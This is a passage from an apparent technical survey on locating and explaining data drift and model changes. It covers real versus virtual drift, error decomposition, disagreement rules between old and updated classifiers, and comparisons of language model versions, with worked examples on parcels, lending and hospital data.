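2. **Propose.** GPT-3, an early large language model, sees five texts from each set and completes a sentence about how they differ. Repeating this with different texts gives 60 candidates.
3. **Verify.** A second model checks each candidate on 400 random pairs of texts, and the method keeps the best five.

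Zhong and colleagues tested this method on 54 pairs of text sets whose differences people had already described. A smaller version of GPT-3 without the verifier or extra training came close to a human description in 7% of cases. Adding both raised this to 61%, and using the largest version raised it to 76%. For some pairs, the best candidate was only correlated with the right answer, as "people need shelter" is correlated with "there is an earthquake". Many researchers had used one of the datasets to test whether a sentence is subjective, but the method correctly described it as a contrast between film reviews and plot summaries.

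*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) lets the user's goal guide the search. Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to images in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*. Their system, VisDiff, writes captions for 20 images from each set and asks GPT-4 what distinguishes the two groups of captions. CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, then ranks the proposals using all the images. Descriptions scored 1 for a perfect match and 0.5 for a partial match. On 50 difficult pairs of sets, such as people doing yoga in the mountains and people meditating there, the top description averaged 0.61 and the best of the top five averaged 0.80. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) replaced the individual captions with a graph summarizing each whole set, and did better than VisDiff in five of six comparisons.

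Newer language models would probably improve these scores, but the differences in the benchmarks are easier to describe than most drift. In VisDiff's test sets, the description is meant to fit every image on one side. If gray foxes appear in only 2% of the zoo's new pictures, a random sample of 20 will contain no gray foxes about two-thirds of the time. Localizing the drift first and describing only the affected pictures would help, and Zhong and colleagues do something close to this when they select typical texts.

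People may also disagree about what counts as a difference. *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of how people compare language model outputs, found that participants had no shared way to measure variation in text. One wondered whether stories with different plots are similar if they are all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido.

### Is the explanation true of the drift?

All these explanations except the verbal descriptions describe a fitted model. An explanation can have high fidelity, meaning that it agrees closely with the model, and still be wrong about the drift, as the linear model's random rankings show. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) cites experiments with known right answers in which explanation methods missed some of the features that mattered or gave them the wrong weights.

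An analyst can test the domain classifier on held-out data to see whether it has learned any drift at all. Comparing explanations from several kinds of model shows which parts depend on the choice of model. To check whether an explanation is complete, the analyst can delete the features it names and train a new domain classifier, as DF-Locate does. If the new classifier still does better than chance, something else changed too. In the zoo example, removing the blue tint would reveal the foxes.

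Verbal descriptions have the advantage that anyone can check them against the data without a model. If the claim is that gray foxes replaced red ones, the keeper can count the red and gray foxes in 50 pictures from each window. A description that passes this test is true, but it may be incomplete or name a side effect instead of the cause.

Explanations also go out of date. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) examined a fraud detection dataset in which the inputs drifted but their relationship to fraud did not. Explanations made before the drift still contained much of what mattered to a retrained model, but were consistently less faithful to it than new ones. The gap stayed about the same from window to window. An operator who retrains a model should therefore produce new explanations too, even if the relationship between inputs and labels has not changed.

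### Do these explanations help people?

In their 2024 survey, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer called for user studies. No published study seems to have tested yet whether drift explanations help people understand or respond to drift. The experiments in this section compare explanations with a known change or a model's output. The judgement that contrasting pairs are intuitive comes from research on explanations in general.

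Evaluation is also neglected in explainable AI more broadly. Stefanowski cites a review of 381 papers in the field, only 5% of which explicitly focused on evaluating their methods in depth. He also reports a survey with 148 responses, in which participants chose the best of several heat maps explaining animal pictures without knowing which method had produced each one. People with experience of explainable AI preferred a method based on typical examples, while people without it preferred one based on automatically discovered concepts. This supports the view that the best explanation depends on the reader, but the survey measured preference rather than understanding and did not involve drift.

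*Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023) came closer by recruiting 20 people to give feedback on 12 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks in which objects or other details had changed. It aimed to adapt an agent's behaviour to what each person wanted, not to compare explanations of a change. A direct test could give water engineers the same alarms with different explanations and record how often they correctly choose between digging for a leak and replacing a sensor.

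## Did the inputs change, or the right answers to them?

Most of the methods described so far examine only the inputs, so they cannot show whether the right answers changed. Suppose a courier company's model predicts "on time" for every parcel going to a city address and "late" for every parcel going to a rural one. Half the parcels go to each kind of address, both before and after the company changes its delivery routes.

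| Address | On time, before | On time, after | Model's error, before | Model's error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 90% | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Rural | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| All parcels | 60% | 40% | 20% | 20% |

Deliveries have become slower everywhere. The mix of addresses is the same as before, so no test of the inputs could detect the slowdown. The model's overall error is also the same, because the model became less accurate in cities and more accurate in rural areas.

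### Why labels are needed

In this example, X is the kind of address and Y is whether the parcel arrives on time. There is no real drift if, once X is known, the time T gives no further information about Y:

P(Y | X, T) = P(Y | X)

*On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) proves that this condition is equivalent to its formal definition of "no real drift". The inputs for which the two sides differ are those whose right answers changed. In this example, the right answer changed for every address, although the drift locus of the inputs alone is empty.

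An analyst normally needs labels to check the condition, because the answers can change in any way while the inputs stay the same. The labels must also come from the same region in both periods. If the company had delivered only to cities before and only to rural addresses after, the share of parcels on time would have fallen from 90% to 10%, and nobody could tell whether either kind of delivery had become slower. Hinder and colleagues point out that comparing the answers to an input x is meaningless unless x can occur in both periods.

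With many features, hardly any two cases have the same x, so the analyst has to pool similar cases. A change in the mix of cases inside a pool can then look like a change in the answers. Suppose city parcels fell from half of all parcels to a quarter, while the share arriving on time stayed at 90% for city parcels and 30% for rural ones. An analyst who pooled all addresses would see the overall share on time fall from 60% to 45% and might conclude that deliveries had become slower.

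This is one reason real drift is harder to detect than drift in general. Some tests can detect any drift in the inputs, or in inputs and labels together, if they have enough data. Hinder and colleagues show that no detector can do the same for real drift on every possible stream. A detector for real drift therefore has to make assumptions, for example that similar inputs have similar answers.

When labels arrive late or never, an analyst can still estimate the model's current performance by simulating the observed change in the inputs on older labeled data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) simulates changes in the population separately from faults in the software that computes the features. In tests on real datasets with simulated faults, this separation generally improved estimates of current performance and of how much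 a repair would help. But an estimate based on old labels applies the old answers to the new inputs, so it would miss the courier's slower deliveries.

### When drift, error and boundary disagree

Many monitoring systems use labels to track the model's error. A rise in error doesn't always mean that the right answers changed and the model needs retraining, though it is usually read that way. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) shows that real drift, a change in error and a change in the best decision boundary can each occur without the others.

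A model's best boundary can move even if every right answer stays the same. For example, the right answer might be "yes" only for x between 1 and 2, while the model can only predict "yes" above some threshold.

| Input | Right answer | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | No | 50% | 10% |
| 1 to 2 | Yes | 40% | 30% |
| 2 to 3 | No | 10% | 60% |

Before the drift, the best threshold is 1, which gets only the 10% of inputs above 2 wrong. After the drift, the same threshold gets 60% wrong. The best threshold is now 3, which makes the model always predict "no" and get 30% wrong. The error rose and the best threshold moved, but there was no real drift. No threshold gets every kind of input right, so the best one depends on how common each kind is.

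A decision tree could use two thresholds and make no errors in either period. Hinder and colleagues prove more generally that virtual drift never requires changing a model that is flexible enough, such as a decision tree or nearest-neighbour classifier, but it can require changing a linear model. In their proof, the right answer is "yes" when two features have the same sign. If the first feature is always negative before the drift and always positive after it, the best linear model has to reverse all its predictions, even though the rule has not changed.

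The parcel example is the opposite case. The right answers changed for every address, but "on time" is still the better prediction for cities and "late" for rural addresses, so the boundary and the overall error did not change. The company might still care a great deal, because three times as many city parcels now arrive late.

A model that predicts probabilities would reveal this change. Suppose it learned before the drift that 90% of city parcels and 30% of rural ones arrive on time. After the drift, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for on time, 0 for late) rises from 0.15 to 0.19, and retraining brings it back to 0.15. This fits a theorem by Hinder and colleagues: for sufficiently flexible models that predict probabilities and are scored by squared error, real drift occurs if and only if no single model is close to the best in all periods.

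The error can also rise when retraining would not help. If a third of the labels become wrong at random, a formerly perfect model has an error of 33%, but it is still the best model available. Conversely, retraining can help when the error has not risen, because the problem has become easier. With a new, more informative measurement procedure, a retrained model might make no errors, while the old model makes as many as before and sets off no alarm.

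According to Hinder and colleagues, when the lowest achievable error stays constant and there is enough training data, retraining will help if and only if the old model's error has risen. Operators rarely know whether these conditions hold. Even if the conditions hold, a rise in error shows only that a new model would do better, not that the right answers changed.

They also tested eight kinds of classifier on eleven datasets in which they could introduce real and virtual drift separately. Virtual drift alone significantly reduced accuracy in every combination except two linear models on one dataset. When they trained on old and new data together, decision trees and nearest neighbours benefited most from data that differed only by virtual drift, while the linear models did not benefit. An operator with a flexible model can therefore often keep old data after virtual drift, but old labels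 are misleading wherever real drift has occurred.

### Finding where the answers changed

If labels are available from both periods, one way to locate real drift is to estimate the answer for each input in each period and take the difference. The 2025 paper *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* looks for a small set of features that can describe this difference. For the parcels, the set is empty, because the chance of arriving on time fell by 20 percentage points at every address. If deliveries had slowed only in cities, the set would contain the feature that records the kind of address.

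Another way is to monitor a model's errors region by region. A decision tree is convenient because it already divides the input space into regions. Mattos de Oliveira Santos (2021), in *A method for interpreting concept drifts in a streaming environment*, built the Interpretable Drift Detector on this idea. It tracks two quantities at each node of a trained tree:

- **Frequency:** the share of cases that reach the node. A change indicates virtual drift.
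- **Accuracy:** the share of those cases that the tree classifies correctly. A change may indicate real drift.

The method finds the normal range of each quantity by repeatedly resampling the training data and taking the middle 95% of the results. It counts a value outside this range as possible drift at that node. In the parcel example, accuracy would fall from 90% to 70% at the city node and rise from 70% to 90% at the rural node, so the method could find both changes, which are not visible in the overall error.

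Mattos de Oliveira Santos demonstrated the method on an artificial stream with ten features. While one feature was disturbed, the share of cases reaching one node rose from 22% to 50%. Disturbing a feature that the tree did not use did not change the frequencies. Disturbing only the labels did not change them either, which is why the method also needs the accuracies. A change in an unused feature may still affect features that the tree does use. For example, if a refinery switches to a different crude oil, a tree without measurements of the oil may show drift in temperatures and pressures, and an experienced operator could work out the cause from these.

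A node's accuracy can fall without real drift, because the mix of inputs inside the node can change. In the threshold example, a node that covers inputs from 1 to 3 and predicts "yes" is right 80% of the time before the drift and 33% after it, even though no input's right answer changed. Splitting the node at 2 would remove the problem, but the analyst would have to know where to split. Testing many nodes also requires correcting for multiple tests.

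### How local drift escapes detectors

Most detectors track a single overall error rate, which doesn't show how errors differ between regions. Aguiar and Cano measured the consequences on 2,760 artificial streams with 2 to 10 classes, 2 to 10 features, and sudden, gradual or incremental drifts. They classified each drift by whether it affected one class or several, and by whether it changed only part of an affected class (local drift) or all of it (global drift). Nine detectors monitored the errors of a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that keeps growing as new data arrive.

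ADWIN and Page-Hinkley gave the best balance between finding drifts and avoiding false alarms. ADWIN compares the average error in the older and newer parts of a window whose length it adjusts. Page-Hinkley adds up deviations from the average error and signals drift when the total becomes too large. The table shows the share of drifts that each found.

| Drift | ADWIN | Page-Hinkley |
|---|---|---|
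| One class, local | 22% | 64% |
| Several classes, local | 30% | 71% |
| One class, global | 39% | 76% |
| Several classes, global | 43% | 76% |

Both detectors missed more local drifts than global ones. A local drift causes few additional errors, and the tree may learn the new pattern before they accumulate. ADWIN detected only 15% of the drifts that added a single new branch to the rule for one class.

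More sensitive detectors don't solve this because they raise too many false alarms. EDDM found 95% of all drifts, but it raised an average of about 63,000 false alarms on streams without drift. ADWIN had the highest precision, yet only 7% of its alarms were correct. Many of the simulated drifts also changed the inputs, for instance by moving a cluster of points, so these figures describe how well error monitors find drift in general, not real drift alone.

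Aguiar and Cano also compared two ways of responding to alarms. Keeping a detector in each branch of the tree and replacing only the branches whose detectors raised an alarm improved average accuracy by about 4 percentage points over a Hoeffding tree with no detector. Replacing the entire tree after an alarm reduced accuracy by 13 to 17 points, with the largest loss for local drift in one class. False alarms probably explain much of this loss, because each one discarded a working model. But the result also supports repairing only the affected region, since a mistaken replacement then does less damage.

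### Dividing a fall in accuracy

When a model becomes less accurate, its operator may want to know how much of the drop came from changes in the inputs and how much from changes in the right answers to them. Separating the two doesn't require a causal graph, unlike causal attribution of a change in the data. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) compares the earlier and later periods on inputs that are common in both.

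Let p(x) and q(x) be the densities of an input before and after. They define a shared distribution S with density proportional to

p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

which is large only where both densities are large. Let L_before(x) and L_after(x) be the model's average error on input x in each period. The total rise in error is the sum of three terms, where E is an average over the distribution in its subscript:

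1. **From the old inputs to the shared ones:** E_S[L_before] − E_before[L_before]. This is large if difficult but familiar inputs became more common.
2. **Changed answers:** E_S[L_after − L_before]. The inputs are the same on both sides, so only a change in the answers can contribute.
3. **From the shared inputs to the new ones:** E_after[L_after] − E_S[L_after]. This is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent before.

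Nobody can sample directly from S, so Cai and colleagues reweight the data they have. They first train a domain classifier. If the windows are equally large, they then weight each "before" case by its predicted probability of being "after", and each "after" case by its predicted probability of being "before", so cases that clearly belong to their own window get little weight.

In the threshold example, the three ranges of x have weights of about 24%, 50% and 25% under S. The old model gets only the last range wrong, so its error is 10% on the old inputs, 25% on the shared ones and 60% on the new ones. The table compares this example with the parcels and with two tests in which Cai and colleagues used census data to predict whether people had jobs. The tests compare populations instead of periods, but the calculation is the same. All figures are percentage points of error.

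| Change | Old to shared inputs | Changed answers | Shared to new inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold example | 15 | 0 | 35 | 50 |
| Parcels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| West Virginia to Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | 8.4 |
| People up to 25 to all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | 17.4 |

Most of the 8.4-point loss between West Virginia and Maryland came from changed answers: people with the same recorded features had different chances of having a job in the two states. Cai and colleagues created this difference by leaving education out of the data. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment. When they added education and trained a new model on the West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%.

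Whether a change counts as real drift therefore depends on which features are in the data, because a change in an unrecorded input looks like a change in the answers. In this case the best remedy was to add a missing feature, which can cost much less than collecting enough new labels to train a model in Maryland.

The choice of features can also move a loss in accuracy from one term of the decomposition to another. Cai and colleagues used satellite images of land use to test DANN, a method that trains a neural network to produce internal features that look alike in both periods. They performed the decomposition on these internal features. With ordinary training, changes in the features accounted for the whole 7.4-point fall in accuracy. With DANN, they accounted for only 1.7 points, but changes in the right answers for the same features accounted for another 5.3, so the total fall was almost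 as large.

The division between the first and third terms is partly arbitrary because it depends on the choice of S. If S is made proportional to the smaller of the two densities, those terms become 10 and 40 points in the threshold example, instead of 15 and 35, and the middle term is still zero.

### When the two periods do not overlap

The model trained on people up to 25 shows the main limit of the decomposition. Its training data contained nobody older, so the zero for changed answers applies only to young people. The 17.2 points show that the model did badly on older people, but there are no earlier answers for them to compare with the new ones. Cai and colleagues suggest collecting data on the missing group, and training a new model on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In another version, the training data included a small share of older people, and reweighting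 the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

If the periods share no inputs, the decomposition is invalid. In the example with the two signs, the first feature is always negative before the drift and always positive after it. The data fit a single rule that held throughout as well as they fit a rule that reversed when the drift occurred. Labelling more inputs like those already seen in either period would not show which is correct, but a few labelled cases from the later period with a negative first feature would.

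*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that such mismatches make the usual measure of how much the answers changed ill-defined and impossible to estimate. It proposes a well-defined replacement and a method for estimating it from finite samples. When the periods share no inputs, however, any measure must compare answers to different inputs, so its result depends on which inputs it treats as comparable.

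### Which group lost the most accuracy?

The zero for the parcels in the decomposition conceals a 20-point loss in cities and an equal gain in the country. The decomposition measures how much changed answers affected average accuracy, so effects in opposite directions can cancel out. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, therefore apply a similar division to subgroups. Their method, SHIFT, has two stages:

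1. **Where?** It tests whether changed inputs or changed answers reduced accuracy by more than a chosen amount in any sufficiently large subgroup. It uses part of the data to find a candidate subgroup and the rest to test it.
2. **How?** If the first test finds a problem, SHIFT checks whether a change involving only a few features is enough to explain the loss.

An expert sets the minimum subgroup size and the loss that counts as serious, so that trivial changes don't set off alarms. Detecting a local change in the answers still takes a lot of data. In a simulation with 8,000 cases from each population, SHIFT detected such a change in 56% of runs, while two general tests detected it in 26% and 6%.

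Singh and colleagues used SHIFT on a model trained in Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance, then applied in Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7 percentage points on average, but by 19.4 points in a subgroup that made up half of the Louisiana data. Demographic features were enough to explain the loss. Updating the model only for this subgroup and these features gave a ROC-AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.73 for retraining it on everything. ROC-AUC here is the chance that someone with public insurance scores higher than someone without it. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that the targeted update was better overall.

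Their other case was a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. When they moved it from an academic hospital to one serving mainly disadvantaged patients, accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average and by 15.4 points in a subgroup containing 42% of the new patients. SHIFT linked both changed inputs and changed answers to one feature, the number of emergency department visits. Singh and colleagues checked how the data had been prepared and found that this number had been extracted differently at each hospital. Once they corrected it, changed inputs no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any subgroup. At least part of the apparent drift therefore came from how the data was extracted, and retraining would have built that difference into the model.

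## How do the decisions of an old and a new model differ?

Operators often respond to drift by updating the model. The people who rely on it then need to know which decisions will change, and comparing old and new data can't show this. In the parcel example, the right answers changed at every address, but the best model's decisions stayed the same. Retraining can also change many decisions even when the data have not drifted.

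A direct comparison takes the old classifier f and the updated classifier g, and looks for the inputs x where

f(x) ≠ g(x)

The disagreement region is the set of inputs on which the old and new models give different outputs. An analyst can find it without true labels by running both models on any input and comparing their outputs. This is easier than locating drift, because one query shows whether the models disagree on an input, while one data point gives little evidence of whether its region has drifted. The analyst still needs labels to find out which model is right.

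### Two changes that nearly cancel out

Suppose a lender's model uses two features, income (x₁) and existing debt (x₂). Both are scaled from 0 to 1, and applicants are spread evenly over the resulting square. The old model approves everyone with x₁ > 0.5. The new one approves everyone with x₁ > 0.4 and x₂ < 0.8.

The approval rate falls only from 50% to 48%, but 18% of applicants get a different decision. A good method should return two rules:

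| Rule | Old model | New model | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 < x₁ ≤ 0.5 and x₂ < 0.8 | Reject | Approve | 8% |
| x₁ > 0.5 and x₂ ≥ 0.8 | Approve | Reject | 10% |

*Agnostic Explanation of Model Change based on Feature Importance* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2022) measures the overall size of such a change by the expected discrepancy, the average of |f(x) − g(x)| over the inputs. In this example it is 0.18, counting approval as 1 and rejection as 0. The paper distinguishes semantic change, which alters a model's outputs, from syntactic change, which alters only how the model is represented. For example, an update can rebuild a decision tree from the root without changing any of its outputs.

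### Learning to predict disagreement

In *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023) treat disagreement as something that a third model can learn to predict. Their method, DeltaXplainer, has four steps:

1. **Pool the data** used to train the two models.
2. **Label each case** 1 if the models disagree on it and 0 if they agree.
3. **Fit a decision tree** to these labels. The user sets the minimum number of cases per leaf.
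4. **Extract the rules.** Each leaf that predicts disagreement becomes a rule. The method merges repeated conditions on a feature, so "above 10, at least 30 and at most 50" becomes "between 30 and 50".

In the lending example, a tree with four splits is enough to recover both rectangles. The rules do not overlap, because each case ends up in exactly one leaf. They don't show which model approves, but the analyst can find out by querying both models on a few cases that fit each rule.

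Rida and colleagues tested DeltaXplainer on electricity prices, forest types and simulated loan applications, using streams of 10,000 cases. They altered the later part of each stream by adding noise to some features, shuffling feature values or shifting several features by a large fixed amount. They trained the old model on the earlier part and the new one on both parts. The table gives the averages for the electricity data when each leaf had to hold at least 1% of the cases. Precision is how often the models disagree on the cases that the rules cover, and recall is the share of all disagreements that the rules cover.

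| Alteration | Precision | Recall | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.52 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| Shuffling | 0.57 | 0.51 | 30.3 |
| Shift | 0.86 | 0.82 | 7.5 |

The method did well only on the shift, which produced disagreements that lie close together. After the noise, it correctly classified 95% of cases as agreement or disagreement, but its scores imply that the models disagreed on only about 5% of cases, so predicting agreement everywhere would have been about as accurate. After the shuffling, the models disagreed on roughly 45% of cases, so even randomly chosen cases would have given a precision of about 0.45.

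The shift is also an easy test. In one loan example, it pushed the later applicants far outside the normal range, and DeltaXplainer correctly located them with four rules, each covering 1% to 2% of the cases. All four rules concern salaries above about 170,000, and one covers applicants over 109 years old. An update that changes decisions about ordinary applicants could be much harder to describe.

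### Short rules or complete ones?

A larger minimum leaf size gives fewer and shorter rules, but can hide a small region of disagreement. If every leaf in the lending example must hold at least 10% of applicants, the 8% rectangle is too small to be a leaf. The tree can widen it to incomes between 0.375 and 0.5, but the models agree on a fifth of the applicants in the wider rectangle. With a minimum of 25%, the tree produces no rule, because no rectangle that large contains mostly disagreements.

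The same thing happened in one of the simulated loan tests. A single rule with two conditions, covering 6.4% of cases, captured every disagreement. When Rida and colleagues raised the minimum leaf size from 2.5% to 10%, the method found a rule in only one of ten runs.

Smaller leaves don't always help. For the shuffled electricity data, lowering the minimum leaf size from 1% to 0.1% raised the number of rules from 30 to 303 but recall only from 0.51 to 0.54. Analysts who report the rules should therefore also report the share of disagreements they cover. Rida and colleagues used the number, length and coverage of rules as proxies for readability and left tests with people to future work.

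A language model can also describe the difference in ordinary language. *VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) gave a language model a sample of inputs with both classifiers' outputs and asked it to describe where they differ. To test the description, a second language model used it to predict one classifier's outputs from the other's. For decision trees that disagreed on 20% to 25% of cases, up to 80% of these predictions were right. This is hardly better than copying the other classifier's outputs, which would be right 75% to 80% of the time. Accuracy rose to 90% when the first language model also received the structure of the trees.

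### Showing how each model decides

Disagreement rules describe where two classifiers disagree, but not how each one reaches its decisions. *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (Haldar, Saha and colleagues, 2023) shows both in one diagram, called a joint surrogate tree. The diagram combines two surrogates, which are decision trees that each imitate one of the classifiers.

Two surrogates fitted separately would be hard to compare, because they might split on different features in a different order, and a leaf of one could overlap many leaves of the other. In a joint tree, the surrogates share their first splits. At each shared node, the algorithm looks for the split that best sorts the outputs of both classifiers together. Once a single further split could perfectly sort the outputs of at least one classifier, the surrogates continue in separate branches. Wherever a leaf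 from one branch overlaps a leaf from the other and their decisions differ, the overlap becomes a disagreement rule.

In the lending example, one split at x₁ = 0.5 reproduces the old model, so the surrogates separate at the root. The old model's branch has that one split, and the new model's branch has two, at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.8. Comparing their leaves gives the same two rules as before. The reader can also see that these rules arise because the lender lowered the income threshold and added a limit on debt.

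Haldar and colleagues compared 26 pairs of classifiers on 13 datasets. Separate surrogates produced 337 rules on average, compared with 21 for joint trees. The joint trees had about the same precision but about 23% lower recall. In an extreme case, separate surrogates covered 32% of the disagreements with 725 rules, while the joint tree covered 2% with nine rules.

They also tried a single tree that predicts disagreement directly, as in DeltaXplainer. The joint trees' F1 was 90% higher on average, but a few pairs on which the single tree scored close to zero inflate this figure. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the single tree used fewer rules. So the best reason to choose a joint tree is that it shows how each model decides, rather than that it finds more disagreements.

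That information was useful in an advertising case where a model predicted too many conversions, meaning successful responses to an ad, among people who did not own their homes. After an attempt to correct this bias, the joint tree showed that the new model predicted conversions for some people in this group, outside the 25 to 34 age range, for whom the old model had not. The correction had made the bias worse for these people.

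### Tracking which features matter

Some models learn continuously, so there is no single old version to compare with a new one. Drift detectors can instead track how much each feature contributes to the model's predictions, as Demšar and Bosnić's does in *Detecting concept drift in data streams using model explanation* (2018).

Muschalik and colleagues use feature importance to explain changes in a model to the person monitoring it. When ADWIN, the error monitor described in the previous section, raises an alarm, their method collects new cases and checks whether the expected discrepancy between the current model and an earlier one exceeds a threshold. If it does, the user sees how much the permutation importance of each feature has changed. The threshold filters out alarms after which the model has hardly changed.

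In one simulation, a model first had to recognize small red objects, and later medium or large objects of any colour. The importance of size rose from about 0.15 to 0.44, while that of colour fell from about 0.15 to 0. Both changes are correct, but they don't show that the effect of size reversed, and the model now rejected the small red objects it used to accept.

Importances can even stay exactly the same when decisions change. Suppose the right decision depends only on income, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At first the lender should approve everyone above 0.4, and later everyone above 0.6. If each model is always right in its own period, shuffling the incomes gives both models an error of

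2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%

Income has an importance of 0.48 in both periods, although the two models make different decisions for the 20% of applicants with incomes between 0.4 and 0.6. Importance measures how much a model depends on a feature, but not where the decision boundary lies.

A feature's importance can also change when its role stays the same. In a second simulation by Muschalik and colleagues, loan approval depended first on age and salary, then on age and education. The method correctly showed education replacing salary, but the importance of age also rose. The old model also relied on commission, which has no direct effect on approval but depends on salary. Muschalik and colleagues advise caution in interpreting such changes unless the model is accurate.

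Later methods update the importances with every new case. *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* (2022) uses a moving average that gives recent cases more weight. *iSAGE* (2023) applies the same idea to Shapley values, which divide the model's total improvement over a constant prediction among the features. Choosing the weight involves the same tradeoff as choosing the length of a window, because too little weight on recent cases mixes in outdated ones and too much makes the scores noisy. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) adds a hypothesis test for each feature that accounts for interactions between features.

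A partial dependence plot can show changes that a single score hides. It sets one feature to a series of values and records the model's average output at each. In the income example, the old curve jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.4 and the new one at 0.6, so the moved boundary is easy to see. *iPDP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) updates such curves as a model learns and adjusts their range when the feature's range drifts. Because the curves are averages, they can hide interactions between features. In the example with income and debt, the new model's debt curve falls to zero at 0.8 but doesn't show that only applicants with incomes above 0.5 lost their approval.

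Importances can also be compared for a single applicant. In *Delta-Audit*, Hemmat and Fatemi (2025) measure how much a model's score for a case drops when they replace one feature with a typical value, then subtract the old model's result from the new one's. They tested 45 pairs of models that differed in their settings. In five pairs with only cosmetic differences, such as a different search algorithm that finds the same neighbours, both models had the same ten most important features. For random forests, the changes in importance had a total size of 36 on average, but their sum missed the actual change in the model's score by about 30, so they are weak evidence of why a decision changed.

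An update can also make earlier explanations wrong. *ReasonX* (2026) compares the conditions for reversing a decision about one person before and after retraining a decision tree. The new tree's conditions were stricter, so some changes that would have reversed the old tree's decision would no longer be enough. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) argues, with language models in mind, that researchers should explain the change itself instead of each version separately.

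### Which inputs should the comparison use?

The size of a disagreement region depends on who applies. In the lending example, 20% of applicants have debts of 0.8 or more. If only 2% did, 1% of all applicants would lose approval under the new model and 9.8% would gain it. The approval rate would then rise from 50% to 58.8% instead of falling, although both models are the same as before.

DeltaXplainer compares the two models on the pooled training data, assuming that the regions of interest lie where there are data. This can leave out a group that is rare in the training data but will be common among future applicants. The comparison needs no labels, so an analyst can add recent applications before anyone knows who will repay.

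Muschalik and colleagues suggest drawing artificial inputs from an assumed distribution when real ones are scarce. Artificial inputs can reveal disagreements between the models in parts of the input space with no real data, but many of these may concern applicants who don't exist. It is therefore safer to search for rules with both kinds of input and then use real applications to measure how many people each rule affects.

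### A real change or retraining noise?

Two models can disagree on many cases even if nothing in the world has changed. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) trained pairs of small neural networks on nine chemistry datasets, giving each network in a pair a different random sample drawn with replacement from the same training data. The paired networks' accuracy differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but they gave different answers for 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules. The 18% disagreement in the lending example falls within this range.

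These datasets had between about 300 and 4,700 training molecules, so models trained on much more data may vary less. The disagreements still matter to the people they affect, such as an applicant whom the new model rejects by chance. But an analyst who attributes them to drift would be mistaking random variation in sampling for a real change, and the next retraining might reverse them.

The lender could measure this noise by retraining the old type of model several times on random samples of the old data and recording how often each applicant's decision changes. A rule describes more than noise if the old and new models disagree much more often on the applicants it covers than two retrainings of the old model do. Prastalo and Jablonka found that even one extra retraining helps. The 30% of molecules on which the retrained model differed most from the existing one included 58% to 100% of those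 whose predicted class changed in other retrainings.

An operator can also reduce the noise before comparing models. Averaging five networks trained on different random samples cut the disagreement by 40% to 54% on every dataset without reducing accuracy. Averaging five networks trained on the same sample from different random starting points did not reliably help, because the noise came mainly from the choice of training data.

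*Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary retraining as a baseline in a study of 78,475 emergency department visits. The model ranks patients by their chance of being admitted to hospital, and staff might review the top 20% first. The update added laboratory results, which some patients did not have yet. The table shows what share of the patients who were later admitted were in the top 20%.

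| Model | All admitted patients | Admitted patients without laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained on the old inputs | 35.9% | 18.8% |
| Updated with laboratory results | 38.4% | 4.2% |
| Updated, with separate thresholds | 38.1% | 18.7% |

The updated model found more of the admitted patients overall but lost most of those without laboratory results. Retraining noise does not explain this loss, because the retrained model still found 18.8% of them. When Siddappa and colleagues replaced the laboratory results with random numbers, the figure was 18.7%. The loss occurred mainly because the updated model had learned that patients without tests are usually at lower risk. This is true on average, but it led the model to rank the seriously ill patients among them lower.

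Among patients without laboratory results, the update reversed 5.7% of the pairs that the original model had ranked correctly. The baseline, retraining alone, reversed 4.0%, so most of these reversals would have happened anyway.

The affected patients are those without laboratory results. The repair in the last row of the table keeps the updated model but sets a separate threshold for these patients, so that they make up the same share of the list as after ordinary retraining. At a second hospital, the list included 22.6% of the admitted patients without laboratory results after ordinary retraining, 4.9% after the update and 22.4% with separate thresholds.

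## What do the outputs of two language model versions reveal?

Disagreements between two of the lender's classifiers are easy to find because each output is either "approve" or "reject". But two versions of a language model rarely write exactly the same answer, so the condition f(x) ≠ g(x) holds for almost every prompt and doesn't help to find what changed. A prompt also has no list of features, such as income and debt, from which to build rules. Even a single version gives different answers to the same prompt, because it usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a distribution.

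Sorting outputs into a few types makes a simple comparison between versions possible. *RADE* (2026) proposes recording whether a system answers, abstains, passes the request on or authorizes an action, and measuring the share of requests for which this type changes between versions. The measure can't detect changes in the content of answers. If both versions answer a medical question but only the new one gives dangerous advice, the request counts as unchanged.

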